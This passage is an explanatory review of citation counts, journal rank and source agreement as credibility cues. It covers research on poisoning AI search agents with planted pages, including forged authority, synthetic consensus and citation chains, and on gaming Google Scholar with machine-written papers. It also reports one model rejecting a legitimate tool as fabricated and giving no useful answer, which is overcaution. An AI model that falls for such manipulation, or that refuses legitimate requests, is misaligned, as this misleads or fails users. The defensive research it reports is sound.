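In a blog post with the same title, *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), Carol Ting objects to sorting papers into passes and failures. She argues that this seems to treat every failed replication as a false positive, which the team behind the psychology project had warned against. She is right that a replication can fail even when the original finding is true, for instance because its sample was too small. But random mistakes of this kind would tend to hide a citation gap, and could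 create one only if they were more common for famous papers. The small number of papers compared seems a more serious weakness, because a few very famous ones can shift an average a lot.

Dougherty and Horne used a larger set of 190 replications, 80 of them successful, and found that citation counts did not predict which ones succeeded. Their data were 13 times more likely if there was no relationship than if there was one. Their best estimate was that highly cited papers replicate slightly more often.

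Part of the disagreement may come from how each team chose its papers. The larger set included the Many Labs projects, which Serra-Garcia and Gneezy left out because the researchers who ran them had selected the papers. If those researchers favoured famous effects they expected to hold up, the larger set would make high citation counts look like a better sign of soundness than they are. Neither study supports treating a high count as a reason to believe a finding.

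The University of Notre Dame's *Machine learning model has the potential to scale up replication research* describes a study of more than 14,000 psychology papers that found no significant difference in citations between replicated and non-replicated work. This evidence is weaker because, for most of the papers, the study used software to estimate whether they would replicate. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that none of three automated methods could consistently predict replication, while two methods of collecting human forecasts were right 76% and 78% of the time.

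The relationship can be positive in other fields. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that mathematical models with reproducible results received about 30% more citations than the others in 2013–2020. Reproducing a model is a different test from repeating an experiment on new people. A biologist who wants to build on someone else's model has to get it to work first, so unusable models may lose citations quickly. A psychologist can cite a striking experiment without trying to repeat it.

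Other proxies aren't much better. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, by Abatayo and 85 co-authors, compared measures of whether findings could be repeated with other possible indicators of credibility. The median correlation, ignoring direction, was 0.08. If half of all papers replicate and an indicator marks half of all papers as credible, a correlation of 0.08 means that 54% of the marked papers replicate, compared with 46% of the rest, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

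### Is the journal a better guide?

An agent can also judge a paper by its journal, which helps with papers too new to have collected citations. The usual measure is the journal impact factor, the average number of citations a journal's recent articles receive in a year.

A journal's average citation count can be a very poor guide to how often a single article was cited. In an example from *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* (2012), the 72 papers that a journal published in 2008 received 5,966 citations the following year, an average of 83 each. One article received 5,624 of those citations, and the other 71 averaged fewer than five.

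Dougherty and Horne compared impact factors and citation counts with errors in 45,144 articles from psychology and neuroscience. Software had recalculated the statistical tests from the numbers reported in each article. Almost 13% of the articles contained at least one mistake that changed whether a result was statistically significant, and in most cases the mistake turned a non-significant result into a significant one. Articles with such a mistake averaged 52 citations, and the rest averaged 47. This small difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the journal's impact factor, field and year.

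Journals with higher impact factors had fewer of these errors. The rate fell from about four per 100 tests in the lowest-ranked journals to just under two in the highest, but almost all of the improvement came between impact factors of 0 and 2. The statistical evidence for significant results was also slightly weaker in high-impact journals. Journal rank might therefore help an agent screen out the worst journals in these fields, but it gives little reason to prefer a famous journal to an ordinary one.

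Experts' ratings of papers agree better with journal rank than with citation counts. The United Kingdom regularly asks panels of academics to rate research from its universities, and *What is the impact of a research publication?* (Fazel and Wolf, 2017) describes a comparison of 15 measures with those ratings. For psychiatry, psychology and neurology, most of the correlations were weak to moderate, and the strongest was with a journal ranking. *High REF scores linked to strong journal impact factors* (Times Higher Education, 2023) reports a positive correlation between ratings and journal impact factors in a later set of more than 96,000 papers, although some of the top-rated work had appeared in less prestigious journals.

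The panels rated papers on originality and significance as well as rigour, so a paper can earn a high rating for an exciting claim that later fails. The panels could also see where each paper was published, which may have influenced their ratings.

### The count after a finding fails

A paper's total citation count almost never goes down. Even if other researchers lose confidence in the paper, its count keeps rising as long as anyone cites it for any reason.

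Many authors who cite a finding that failed to replicate don't mention the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy examined about 2,000 citations of such findings from after the replication projects published their results, and only 12% acknowledged the failure. The gap in yearly citations between papers that failed to replicate and papers that replicated also did not change significantly afterward.

Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed a larger sample of 228 papers that had failed to replicate. They estimated that citations fell by 14% on average and that the decline grew over time. The earlier study stopped in 2019, only a few years after the replications, which may have been too soon to detect a gradual decline.

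A 14% drop in yearly citations after a failed replication is too small to help an agent that sorts papers by total citations. A paper with 1,000 citations that had been gaining 50 a year would gain 43 a year instead, so after five years it would have 1,215 citations rather than 1,250.

Economics may correct itself even less. In *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer looked at replications that the *American Economic Review* published as comments between 2010 and 2020. Other researchers barely cited the comments, and even comments that identified substantial problems had no effect on citations of the original papers. But when the team surveyed the original authors and their critics, the two sides often disagreed about whether the finding still stood, so continuing to cite the original paper isn't always a mistake.

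A retraction is a clearer signal, since the journal withdraws the paper. Researchers cite retracted papers significantly less, as Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note, but don't stop entirely. Schneider and colleagues (2020) tracked citations to a clinical trial of omega-3 supplements for lung disease that a journal had retracted in 2008 because of falsified data. Eleven years later, papers were still citing it as evidence. Of the 112 citations made after the retraction that the researchers could check in context, 107 did not mention the retraction.

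Most highly cited findings may never be tested directly. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* identified 89 highly cited clinical studies and found an eligible replication for only 24. For the other 65, a high citation count means that many people used the result, but whether it would hold up is unknown.

### Bought and invented citations

Citation counts affect careers, so some researchers inflate their own. They can cite themselves excessively or join a citation cartel, a group of authors or journals that agree to cite one another. Some editors and reviewers also pressure authors into citing particular work.

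Google Scholar's citation counts are easy to manipulate because it indexes almost any document that looks like a paper. It is also very widely used. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues surveyed staff at ten leading universities for *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024). Most respondents said they considered citations when judging candidates for jobs or promotion, and over 60% of that group got the numbers mainly from Google Scholar. Fewer than 2% of the people contacted replied, so the exact shares are uncertain.

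Ibrahim and colleagues then invented a university and a researcher there who specialised in fake news. They had ChatGPT write 20 papers under his name that cited only one another, and uploaded them to three preprint servers, which host papers before peer review. Google Scholar listed him with 380 citations and as the 36th most cited scientist in his field. It also counted citations to papers that didn't exist. One server later deleted his account and papers, but the citations from them stayed on Google Scholar.

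Forgers can inflate citation counts by using a language model to write fake papers that cite one another. If *n* papers all cite one another, they produce *n*(*n* − 1) citations, so 20 papers can produce 380 and 100 papers can produce 9,900. Ten times as many papers yield about a hundred times as many citations.

The 2024 experiment worked even though the weakness had been described more than a decade earlier. *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* warned in 2012 that anyone could copy the example of Ike Antkare, an invented scientist with an impressive citation record. In *The Google Scholar Experiment*, Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013) described how false papers had inflated the citation counts of both researchers and journals.

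Citations can also be bought. While investigating a suspicious profile, Ibrahim and colleagues found a company advertising a citation-boosting service, and they bought 50 citations for their invented author. The citations came from five papers, four of them in the same special issue of a journal that mainly covers chemistry. In two of the five papers, the main text didn't cite anything in the reference list. Forged web pages can cite each other in much the same way, but these citations came from a journal.

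To detect some kinds of manipulation, the researchers propose the *c*²-index, the largest number *n* for which *n* different papers each cite a scientist at least *n* times. Almost all scientists score very low, because most papers cite any one person only once or twice. One suspicious author had exactly 45 citations from each of 45 papers, or 2,025 in total, all in the same year. Leading scientists can also score highly, since others often cite several of their papers together. The researchers therefore also consider what share of a scientist's citations arrives in bulk. A seller could avoid detection by spreading the purchased citations over more papers, but this would cost more.

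A more selective database offers some protection. Scopus admits only journals that an independent board has approved. Five suspicious authors had 96% fewer citations on Scopus than on Google Scholar in their peak year, while comparable ordinary authors had 43% fewer. In the costly signalling model, the board raises *b*, the cost of the cue to a dishonest author, but its selection also excludes many genuine citations. An operator who wants an agent to use citation counts should therefore choose the database carefully.

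### A disease that didn't exist

A paper can be persuasive because of its scholarly format, even before anyone cites it. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by computer screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that they described it in two blog posts and two preprints.

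The hoax was deliberately obvious to anyone who read the papers. The lead author's name translated as "lying loser", and at least one paper said that it was made up. The supposed funders included the University of Fellowship of the Ring, according to Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*.

By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania an intriguing and relatively rare condition. Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, but others were to questions that only mentioned discoloured eyelids.

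*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India also mistook the preprints for genuine work and cited them in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted their paper. Before the retraction, an agent that looked for peer-reviewed citations of the preprints would have found this one.

The case doesn't show how much the scholarly format contributed. The chatbots could have learned of the disease from the blog posts, and no other page contradicted those posts because the word was new. The systems are also more than two years old. Repeating the test on current agents would give results that are hard to interpret, since a search for bixonimania now finds articles about the hoax.

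### How models react to a citation beside a claim

Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested how a citation affects a model that can't read the cited work. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench (unrelated to the PageRank-based benchmark of the same name by Yao and colleagues), contains about 110,000 true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. The researchers presented each claim with a real or fabricated citation that gave an author, a journal or other venue, and a year. They also presented the claims without a citation for comparison.

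They tested seven models, from small open-weight ones to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini. Another model, Qwen3-8B, received the correct answer and judged whether each response was a hallucination, meaning here that it was factually wrong. The clearest result concerned true claims with fabricated citations. These are the rates for four of the models:

| Model | Errors on true claims without a citation | Errors on true claims with a fabricated citation |
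|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% |

The error rate also rose for the other three models, by 4 to 22 percentage points. Real citations raised the error rate in six of the seven models.

Khurana and colleagues describe this as a failure to reason well under pressure from authority. But a model that simply deferred to citations would have accepted more of the true claims, and so made fewer errors on them. Deference would also have led to more errors on false claims, yet Claude, GPT 5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B made fewer when a fabricated citation was attached, by 6.5 points for Claude and 13.9 for Llama. These three models seem to have become more likely to reject any claim with a citation, whether it was true or false. Both Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made slightly more errors on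 false claims, which looks like deference.

Models may be partly right to be suspicious in this experiment. Half of the citations came from a different subject from the claim, and a medical fact that cites a law journal should look odd, though a good model would doubt the citation and still accept the fact. The "real" citations for general knowledge were also borrowed from the other subjects, so they were genuine papers unrelated to the claim. Fabricated citations did the most damage in general knowledge, with error rates on true claims of up to 78%.

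The prestige of the journal made almost no difference to error rates. The researchers sorted 480 venues into four tiers, and the rates varied by less than four points between tiers, with no consistent order. A forger would gain little by inventing a paper in a famous journal instead of an obscure one. Wording mattered more. In most models, phrases such as "According to", placed before the claim, were among the most disruptive.

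Schuster and colleagues found that models strongly prefer some types of source, but their models had to choose between two claims about fictional people. Here a model was given one claim at a time and had often already learned the answer. Neither experiment put a citation count next to a claim, so we can't tell from them whether "cited 2,000 times" would influence a model as a newspaper's circulation did.

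The judge gave only a yes-or-no verdict, which can't distinguish a model that denied a fact from one that made some other mistake. Two human annotators checked a sample of 1,500 responses, so the verdicts probably aren't arbitrary. Gemma 3 4B was wrong about 24% of the time on true claims with fabricated citations but 42% of the time on false claims without any citation, which doesn't fit the paper's broader claim that the first condition was the worst for every model. The models also answered from memory, whereas an agent that can open the cited paper, or discover that it doesn't exist, has a way to resolve its doubts.

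### Do more citations make readers trust an answer?

People who use AI search see another kind of count, the number of references attached to the answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, had participants ask a chatbot questions and showed them answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although people who were already doubtful may have been more likely to check.

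*Search Arena* (Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 12,000 votes cast outside the laboratory by people who compared answers from two AI search systems. Voters tended to prefer answers with more citations, including citations that didn't support the claims beside them. This agrees with the experiment by Aral and colleagues, in which even invented links increased trust.

A model's citation may not show where its answer came from. Khurana and colleagues mention a finding by Dassen and colleagues that, in systems that answer from retrieved documents, the model added up to 57% of citations after it had settled on an answer. Training a model on users' preferences will reward extra citations whether or not they support the text.

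## Does agreement among several pages make a claim more reliable?

Most of the cues so far depend on records that an agent rarely receives, but an agent with several results can check for agreement itself. If five pages give the same answer, it looks safer than an answer from one page. How much safer it is depends on whether the five answers have independent origins.

### When agreement counts

Suppose a claim has even odds of being true, and a page is twice as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. That is a likelihood ratio of 2, so one such page raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. If three pages make the claim and their authors worked independently, the ratios multiply:

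odds = 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89%

Now suppose the second and third pages are copies of the first. They would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, so each has a ratio of 1:

odds = 1 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 to 1, or 67%

Pages that copy another page add no further evidence for its claim. If a seller wrote all three pages to promote a product, even the first has a likelihood ratio of 1, because the seller would have published it whether or not the claim was true. If the claim started with a 50% probability of being true, it stays at 50%.

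An agent usually doesn't know which of these cases it is in. Let *c* be the chance that the second and third pages are copies, and suppose a page makes the claim 60% of the time if it is true and 30% if it is false. Three independent pages all make it with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 if it is true and 0.3³ = 0.027 if it is false. Copies all make it whenever the original does, so their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3. Together:

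likelihood ratio = (0.216 × (1 − *c*) + 0.6 × *c*) ÷ (0.027 × (1 − *c*) + 0.3 × *c*)

| Chance of copying before seeing the pages | Likelihood ratio of three agreeing pages | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 89% |
| 10% | 4.7 | 82% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 71% |
| 100% | 2 | 67% |

A 50% chance of copying removes most of the benefit of agreement. Copies always agree, while independent pages often don't, so agreement is evidence of copying. In the 50% row, the chance that the pages are copies rises to 79% once all three agree.

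Pages are independent in the sense that matters here if their mistakes are unrelated, regardless of who owns them. Two authors who have never met will make the same error if they both trust a textbook that contains it. But a newspaper that repeats a claim only after checking it adds evidence, even though it got the claim from someone else.

### How copies come to look independent

A company's press release can become dozens of news stories, each with its own headline and byline. Newspapers reprint agency reports, aggregators summarise the newspapers, and language models reword the summaries. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) point out in *EchoSpec* that the primary source that settles a question may appear only once among these restatements.

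*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gives an invented example in which all the pages an agent finds give 1204 as the founding date of a place called Veramoor. The pages cite one another in a chain that ends at an anonymous forum post, whose author admits to guessing. GPT-4o mini called the date "widely documented".

Links and quotations can reveal a chain of copying, publication dates suggest who copied whom, and similar wording can expose a copy that doesn't link to its source. But any of these clues can be missing or wrong. For example, a story based on a press release may not mention the release.

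Even when the links are in plain view, most models make little use of them. Jiao and colleagues gave 12 models 100 pairs of page sets about fictional subjects. All the pages had the same neutral style, and the two sets in a pair differed in just two citations. In one set the pages all went back to a single origin, and in the other they rested on two independent ones. The researchers counted how often each model presented the claim as established fact. These are seven of the models:

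| Model | One shared origin | Two independent origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

Only the first three changed their answers decisively. The others sometimes read the links correctly. Asked directly, GPT-4.1 correctly named the single origin in 91 of the 100 shared-origin sets, yet it treated the claim as established in 89. Similarly, in a separate test of 30 cases with a weak origin, GPT-4o mini still presented 22 of the claims as fact when the researchers spelled out which page cited which. It presented none as fact when they told it what kind of source the claim rested on, so it could act on a conclusion about the evidence that it had not drawn itself.

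Operators can face the same problem when they ask several agents to check one another. In one experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), where the agents all read the same feed, their acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50% whether the system took a majority vote or had a judge review the original material. Agents that share a model family or a search tool may also provide much less independent information than you would expect from their number, according to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026).

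### Questions with few pages

Agreement is easiest to manufacture on topics that few people have written about. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term *data void* in 2018 for search queries that turn up few or no results. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) contrasts searches for "basketball" with searches for "underwater basket weaving", which has far fewer pages about it. Three false pages will probably never reach the top ten results if they compete with thousands of good pages about basketball, but they will be a majority if an obscure topic has only two good pages.

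Most data voids do no harm until many people suddenly search for the same term, for example after breaking news or when a reporter uses an unfamiliar phrase, according to a summary of *Data voids*. Manipulators may then fill the gap before anyone else does. They can also invent a term and supply the pages for it. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls people who wanted to build "an ecology around the terms" rather than attract visitors to a single site. A reader who looked up such a term would find several sites that seemed to confirm one another.

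Lateral reading protects readers less in a data void, because the other sites they check may come from the same people as the first. The invented disease bixonimania was a small data void of this kind.

### Planting a consensus

Chen and colleagues used a test they call SearchGEO to measure how well manufactured agreement works. They wrote 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and chose a product or service for an imaginary attacker to promote. For a question about supplements for type 2 diabetes, the target was an invented product called GlucoBalance Pro.

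Each of 13 models could search as often as it liked. Its first search always returned a saved list of real Google results, and in the manipulated cases planted pages replaced either the first result or the first three. Follow-up searches on other subjects went to the live web and returned only genuine results. Each model answered 44 questions under six kinds of manipulation and once without any, for a total of 4,004 cases. Another model judged whether each answer recommended the target, counting recommendations with caveats such as "consult your doctor". No answer recommended the target when the results were not manipulated.

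Three of the manipulations were technical, using hidden text or misleading snippets, and on average they succeeded less than 3% of the time. The other three imitated signs of trustworthiness:

| Condition | Planted pages | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forged authority | One page that appears to come from an institution or expert | 14.2% |
| Synthetic consensus | Three pages of different types that make the same recommendation without citing one another | 24.8% |
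| Citation chain | An apparent authority, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% |

The citation chain visibly depends on one page, so a careful reader should find it less convincing than three pages that seem unrelated. On average, the models found it more convincing. The texts also differed between conditions, so the citations may not fully explain the result, but it fits Jiao and colleagues' finding that most models don't give less weight to pages that share an origin.

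The differences between models were larger still. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the target in its 264 manipulated cases, an attack success rate of 0.0%. These are five of the other 12 models:

| Model | All six manipulations | Forged authority | Synthetic consensus | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
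| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

The overall rates understate how vulnerable the weaker models are, because half of the manipulations hardly worked on any model. Gemini 3 Flash's overall rate was 31.4%, but it recommended the planted product in almost three-quarters of the synthetic consensus cases.

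The two most resistant models seem to have resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that some results looked coordinated and based its answers on the rest. GPT-5.4 mini searched only 1.4 times per question on average, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied mainly on knowledge from training. That would protect it only on subjects its training covered.

The success rate of citation chains also varied by subject, from 66% in consumer technology and 42% in law to 23% in health and 18% in finance. In 15% of the citation-chain cases that the judge counted as failures, the answer still moved towards the attacker's claim by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

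All these rates assume that the attacker has already got the planted pages into the search results. The test doesn't measure how often that would happen, and in practice search engines would filter out or bury many of the pages. If planted pages appeared for only one question in 20, a success rate of 24.8% would mean about one corrupted answer in 80.

Two other features of the design probably helped the attacker. The researchers replaced any target name that matched a real product, so the genuine results couldn't contain a bad review of it. In effect, each target was a small data void. About 30% of the genuine results were only snippets, which may have made the planted pages look more thorough.

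### More sources or more copies?

Chen and colleagues then varied the number of planted pages, using only Gemini 3 Flash. Synthetic consensus succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Citation chains showed a similar rise. Repeating a single authoritative page two or three times made almost no difference. Rank had no clear effect either. Three consensus pages succeeded 77% of the time at the top of the list, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance.

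This model was therefore right to ignore plain repetition and, in principle, to give distinct sources more weight. But it wrongly treated pages that looked distinct as independent.

The result on repetition conflicts with *Whose Facts Win?*, in which Schuster and colleagues found that adding a second copy of a table was enough to make every model change which fact it preferred. Their models were older and weaker, but differences between the tasks could also matter. Those models had to choose immediately between two equally plausible facts about a fictional subject, with no other information, so a slight preference could decide the answer. Gemini 3 Flash had at least seven genuine results and could recommend something else, search again or use its existing knowledge.

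The kind of copy may also matter. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that models strongly discount exact repetitions, but paraphrases seem to avoid this discount. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models up to ten documents that opposed their initial answer to a yes-or-no question. Different documents changed the answer in 63% to 68% of cases, while paraphrases of a single document changed it in 70% to 77%.

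Naphade removed the URLs and dates, so the models had no source names to help them notice that the paraphrases had one origin. Distinct documents worked better when there were only one or two, but paraphrases worked better as the number grew. The paraphrases' advantage shrank for the largest model when it first saw one document on each side. Asking the models to reason step by step barely changed the results, but Naphade asked for the reasoning after the model had answered, so it may only have justified the answer already given. A lack of reasoning could therefore still explain what Schuster and colleagues saw.

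*EchoSpec* shows that copies can also mislead an agent by keeping better evidence out of its search results. Yang and colleagues added paraphrased copies of a false claim to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The agents, built on small open-weight models, saw three passages per search and could search up to four times. The passage with the right answer was always available, but eight copies of the false claim overturned 58% to 73% of the answers the agents had previously got right.

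In three of the agents, the researchers separated the cases in which the agent found the right passage from those in which it didn't:

| | One false copy | Eight false copies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent found the right passage | 53–72% of cases | 20–31% of cases |
| Switched to the false answer after finding it | 27–39% | 25–34% |
| Switched to the false answer without finding it | 52–66% | 70–85% |

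Once an agent had found the right passage, eight copies were no more persuasive than one. The copies did harm by filling the top results and ending the search early. The table probably overstates how much finding the passage helped, because the questions on which agents found it may have been easier in other respects. Still, the pattern could explain why repetition had so little effect in SearchGEO, where planted pages never took up more than three of the ten places.

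Copying a correct claim also raised accuracy. With eight copies, it rose from 17–26% to 48–57%, though these copies contained no more evidence than the copies of false claims.

Not every agent responds to the number of distinct sources as Gemini 3 Flash did. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave research agents false documents attributed to different institutions. Across six combinations of open-source software and model, one document led to a false conclusion in 54.7% of reports, three in 61.0% and five in 58.3%. But for Google's Gemini Deep Research, the rate rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three. The clear increases in these two studies both come from Google systems, and other companies' models may react differently. However, Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend* reports a rise in a third study,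 from between 38% and 51% with one manipulated page to 62% with several.

When a single page is already persuasive enough, agreement among several can add little. In a simulation from *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), agents accepted a false claim 88.1% of the time when one of their ten search results was fabricated, and at least 98% of the time when five or more were.

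### Telling agents to be careful

Chen and colleagues tested a defensive prompt on three of the more vulnerable models. The prompt ranked types of evidence in five tiers, instructed the model to treat web content as potentially hostile, and required two or three independent sources before the model accepted a claim. They also ran the three models inside OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with its default settings except for a few changes to make the results comparable.

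| Model | No defence | Defensive prompt | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The prompt helped all three models, but three planted pages that don't cite one another appear to meet its requirement for independent sources. With the prompt, synthetic consensus still worked on Gemini 3 Flash in 55% of cases, and citation chains worked as often as before.

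OpenClaw's effect varied more. It made two of the models safer, but it raised the success rate of forged authority on Gemini 3 Flash from 27% to 59%. The researchers didn't find out which part of the software was responsible. One of their changes was to add an instruction to search, because MiniMax M2.7 almost never searched without it. Not searching keeps an agent away from planted pages, but also from everything else on the web.

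Other studies found similarly mixed results. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, telling one agent to verify evidence lowered its rate of false conclusions from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. In Yang and colleagues' test, neither a defensive prompt nor software that removed near-duplicates reduced the effect of eight copies. That makes sense if the main problem is that the agent never found a passage it needed, because advice on weighing evidence can't supply the missing passage.

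### When caution goes too far

A model can also fail by distrusting everything, which protects it from being misled but makes it useless. Chen and colleagues tested this with questions about which "skill", or add-on, to install in OpenClaw for tasks such as payroll or trading. A bad recommendation here is riskier than most because the user may install the software.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which no manipulation had fooled in the main test, gave no useful answer in any of ten cases with clean search results. In eight of them, it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe. GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten sensibly. When the researchers planted three pages recommending an invented skill, Claude refused every time, while GPT-5.4 mini always recommended the skill and gave the command to install it.

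GPT-5.4 mini had resisted more than 99% of the manipulations in the main test. If it did so by relying on information from its training, its failure here isn't surprising, because its training data probably contained much less about OpenClaw's add-ons than about password managers or diabetes. It also accepted invented skills for two other AI agent systems in 11 of 12 cases, so the problem wasn't limited to OpenClaw.

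Claude was overcautious in a narrower range of cases. It didn't reject the legitimate product in any of the three clean cases about another agent system or the eight about ordinary developer tools. The researchers also changed four of the OpenClaw tasks so that the skill would only read information, for example reporting flight prices instead of booking a flight. Claude then stopped rejecting OpenClaw, but it still gave no useful answer in three of the four tasks.

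## How often do AI search products in use trust bad sources?

In the SearchGEO experiment, Chen and colleagues planted pages directly in the search results. On the live web, a bad page has to reach the results before an AI search product can use it. Researchers, journalists and companies have tested how often products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity use bad pages. Some counted how often a product cites a bad page, and others counted how often it repeats or recommends what the page claims, so their percentages don't all measure the same thing.

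### Content farms in the search results

In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 8,933 top-ranked search results for questions like those users ask. They flagged 380 of them (4.3%) as content farms or similarly poor sites, marked by shallow text, heavy advertising or a lack of verifiable sources. They didn't check the pages' claims, so some of the 380 may have been accurate and some of the rest wrong.

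If each search returns five results and each result has a 4.3% chance of being a poor page, about one search in five will include at least one poor page. The real share is probably lower, because poor pages tend to cluster on the same subjects.

The researchers also put 1,000 health questions to an agent with and without web search. They focused on obscure, unsettled questions, which are more likely to bring up poor pages. Searching changed the agent's yes-or-no answer in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. The agent used Qwen3-8B, a small model, and some of its answers might have changed if the researchers had just asked twice.

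The main experiment, in late 2025, tested agents built for the study from 17 models and added one unreliable page to five genuine search results. An attack succeeded if the answer did the intended harm, such as repeating misinformation or promoting a product. Attacks on GPT-4.1 mini succeeded in 90.5% of cases when it received the results of a single fixed search. When the models could run up to three searches of their own, attacks succeeded in 77.8% of cases against GPT-4.1 mini and 4.6% against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

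The bad page was always last in the list, so a high rank can't explain its influence. The cues in its favour were topical match and novelty, since it gave an up-to-date answer to the exact question.

GPT-4.1 mini also tended to stop searching too early. It failed in 74% of cases when it could use up to nine searches, but in only 37% when the researchers made it use all nine. A reminder that websites may be unreliable helped very little. A second model that screened the results caught only 44% of the bad pages but still cut failures by about half.

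These failure rates are much higher than a user should expect. Dong, Guo and colleagues kept only test cases that had already misled Qwen3-8B, and the false pages described events from after the models' training, so the models couldn't check them from memory. They say their rates measure how agents react in a simulation, not how often deployed products fail.

### The Cactus Gravity Protocol

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University (2026) tested real AI search products by publishing false articles about an invented technique, the Cactus Gravity Protocol. It supposedly reduced cavitation (the formation of bubbles) in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%. In April 2026 they posted the articles on nine public platforms, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese site Zhihu. They chose platforms that AI search tools often cite, then questioned ten of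 the tools every day for a week.

They did the same with an invented keyboard and with a real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, to which they added a made-up statistic.

| Topic | Tools that cited the articles | Answers citing them, from a tool's first citation onward | Answers citing them, whole week (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 39% |
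| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 9% |
| Real debate | 3 of 10 | 19% | 5% |

The third column leaves out tools that never cited the articles and the days before a tool first cited one. The last column includes both, assuming the 1,004 answers were split equally among the topics. Across all three topics, 17.5% of answers cited an article, but only 7.5% repeated one of its distinctive names or numbers. DeepSeek never cited any of the articles.

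Topical match failed as a cue for the invented concept because the planted articles were the only pages on the subject. The keyboard was also invented, but a tool asked for a good keyboard could recommend a real one. The programming debate already had plenty of pages about it. These results fit the idea that competing pages protect users, though the topics also differed in other ways.

Liu and colleagues then tried ten more invented topics, including a soymilk shop and a television show. They counted a topic as a success if just one of its 210 answers cited a planted post, and nine of the ten succeeded, all but an aroma storage box. Over all 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted post and 28.8% repeated a detail from one. No genuine page could answer these questions, so the best response was to say that no reliable information was available.

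The hosting site strongly affected how easily articles got into AI search answers. In each of five matched pairs of articles about little-known travel destinations, the one on the frequently cited platform appeared first. On the less cited platforms, it took at least 20 posts to appear in the answers, and 40 posts on a self-hosted site got no citations within a week.

The tools, or the search engines behind them, therefore seem to favour some site names over others. But a site's name is weak evidence about the author when anyone can open an account there. The researchers tried to post on 22 platforms connected with commonly cited domains, and 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting. In the costly signalling model, *b* is close to zero on these platforms.

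Liu and colleagues deleted all the articles after 11 days, but some tools were still citing them four days later.

### Single pages and stunts

For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published a single page on each of 56 topics with little reliable coverage, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about those topics. The planted page appeared in 31% of answers, nearly always as a citation. The tools attached a warning to only 26.8% of those answers.

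The rate was 42.3% for pages on an established domain or on a new one that the researchers had submitted to search engines. If the test used its three levels of visibility equally often, the rate for new domains they had not submitted was about 8%. So the search engine kept out most of the least visible pages. The user's tone, whether sceptical, neutral or excited, made no large difference.

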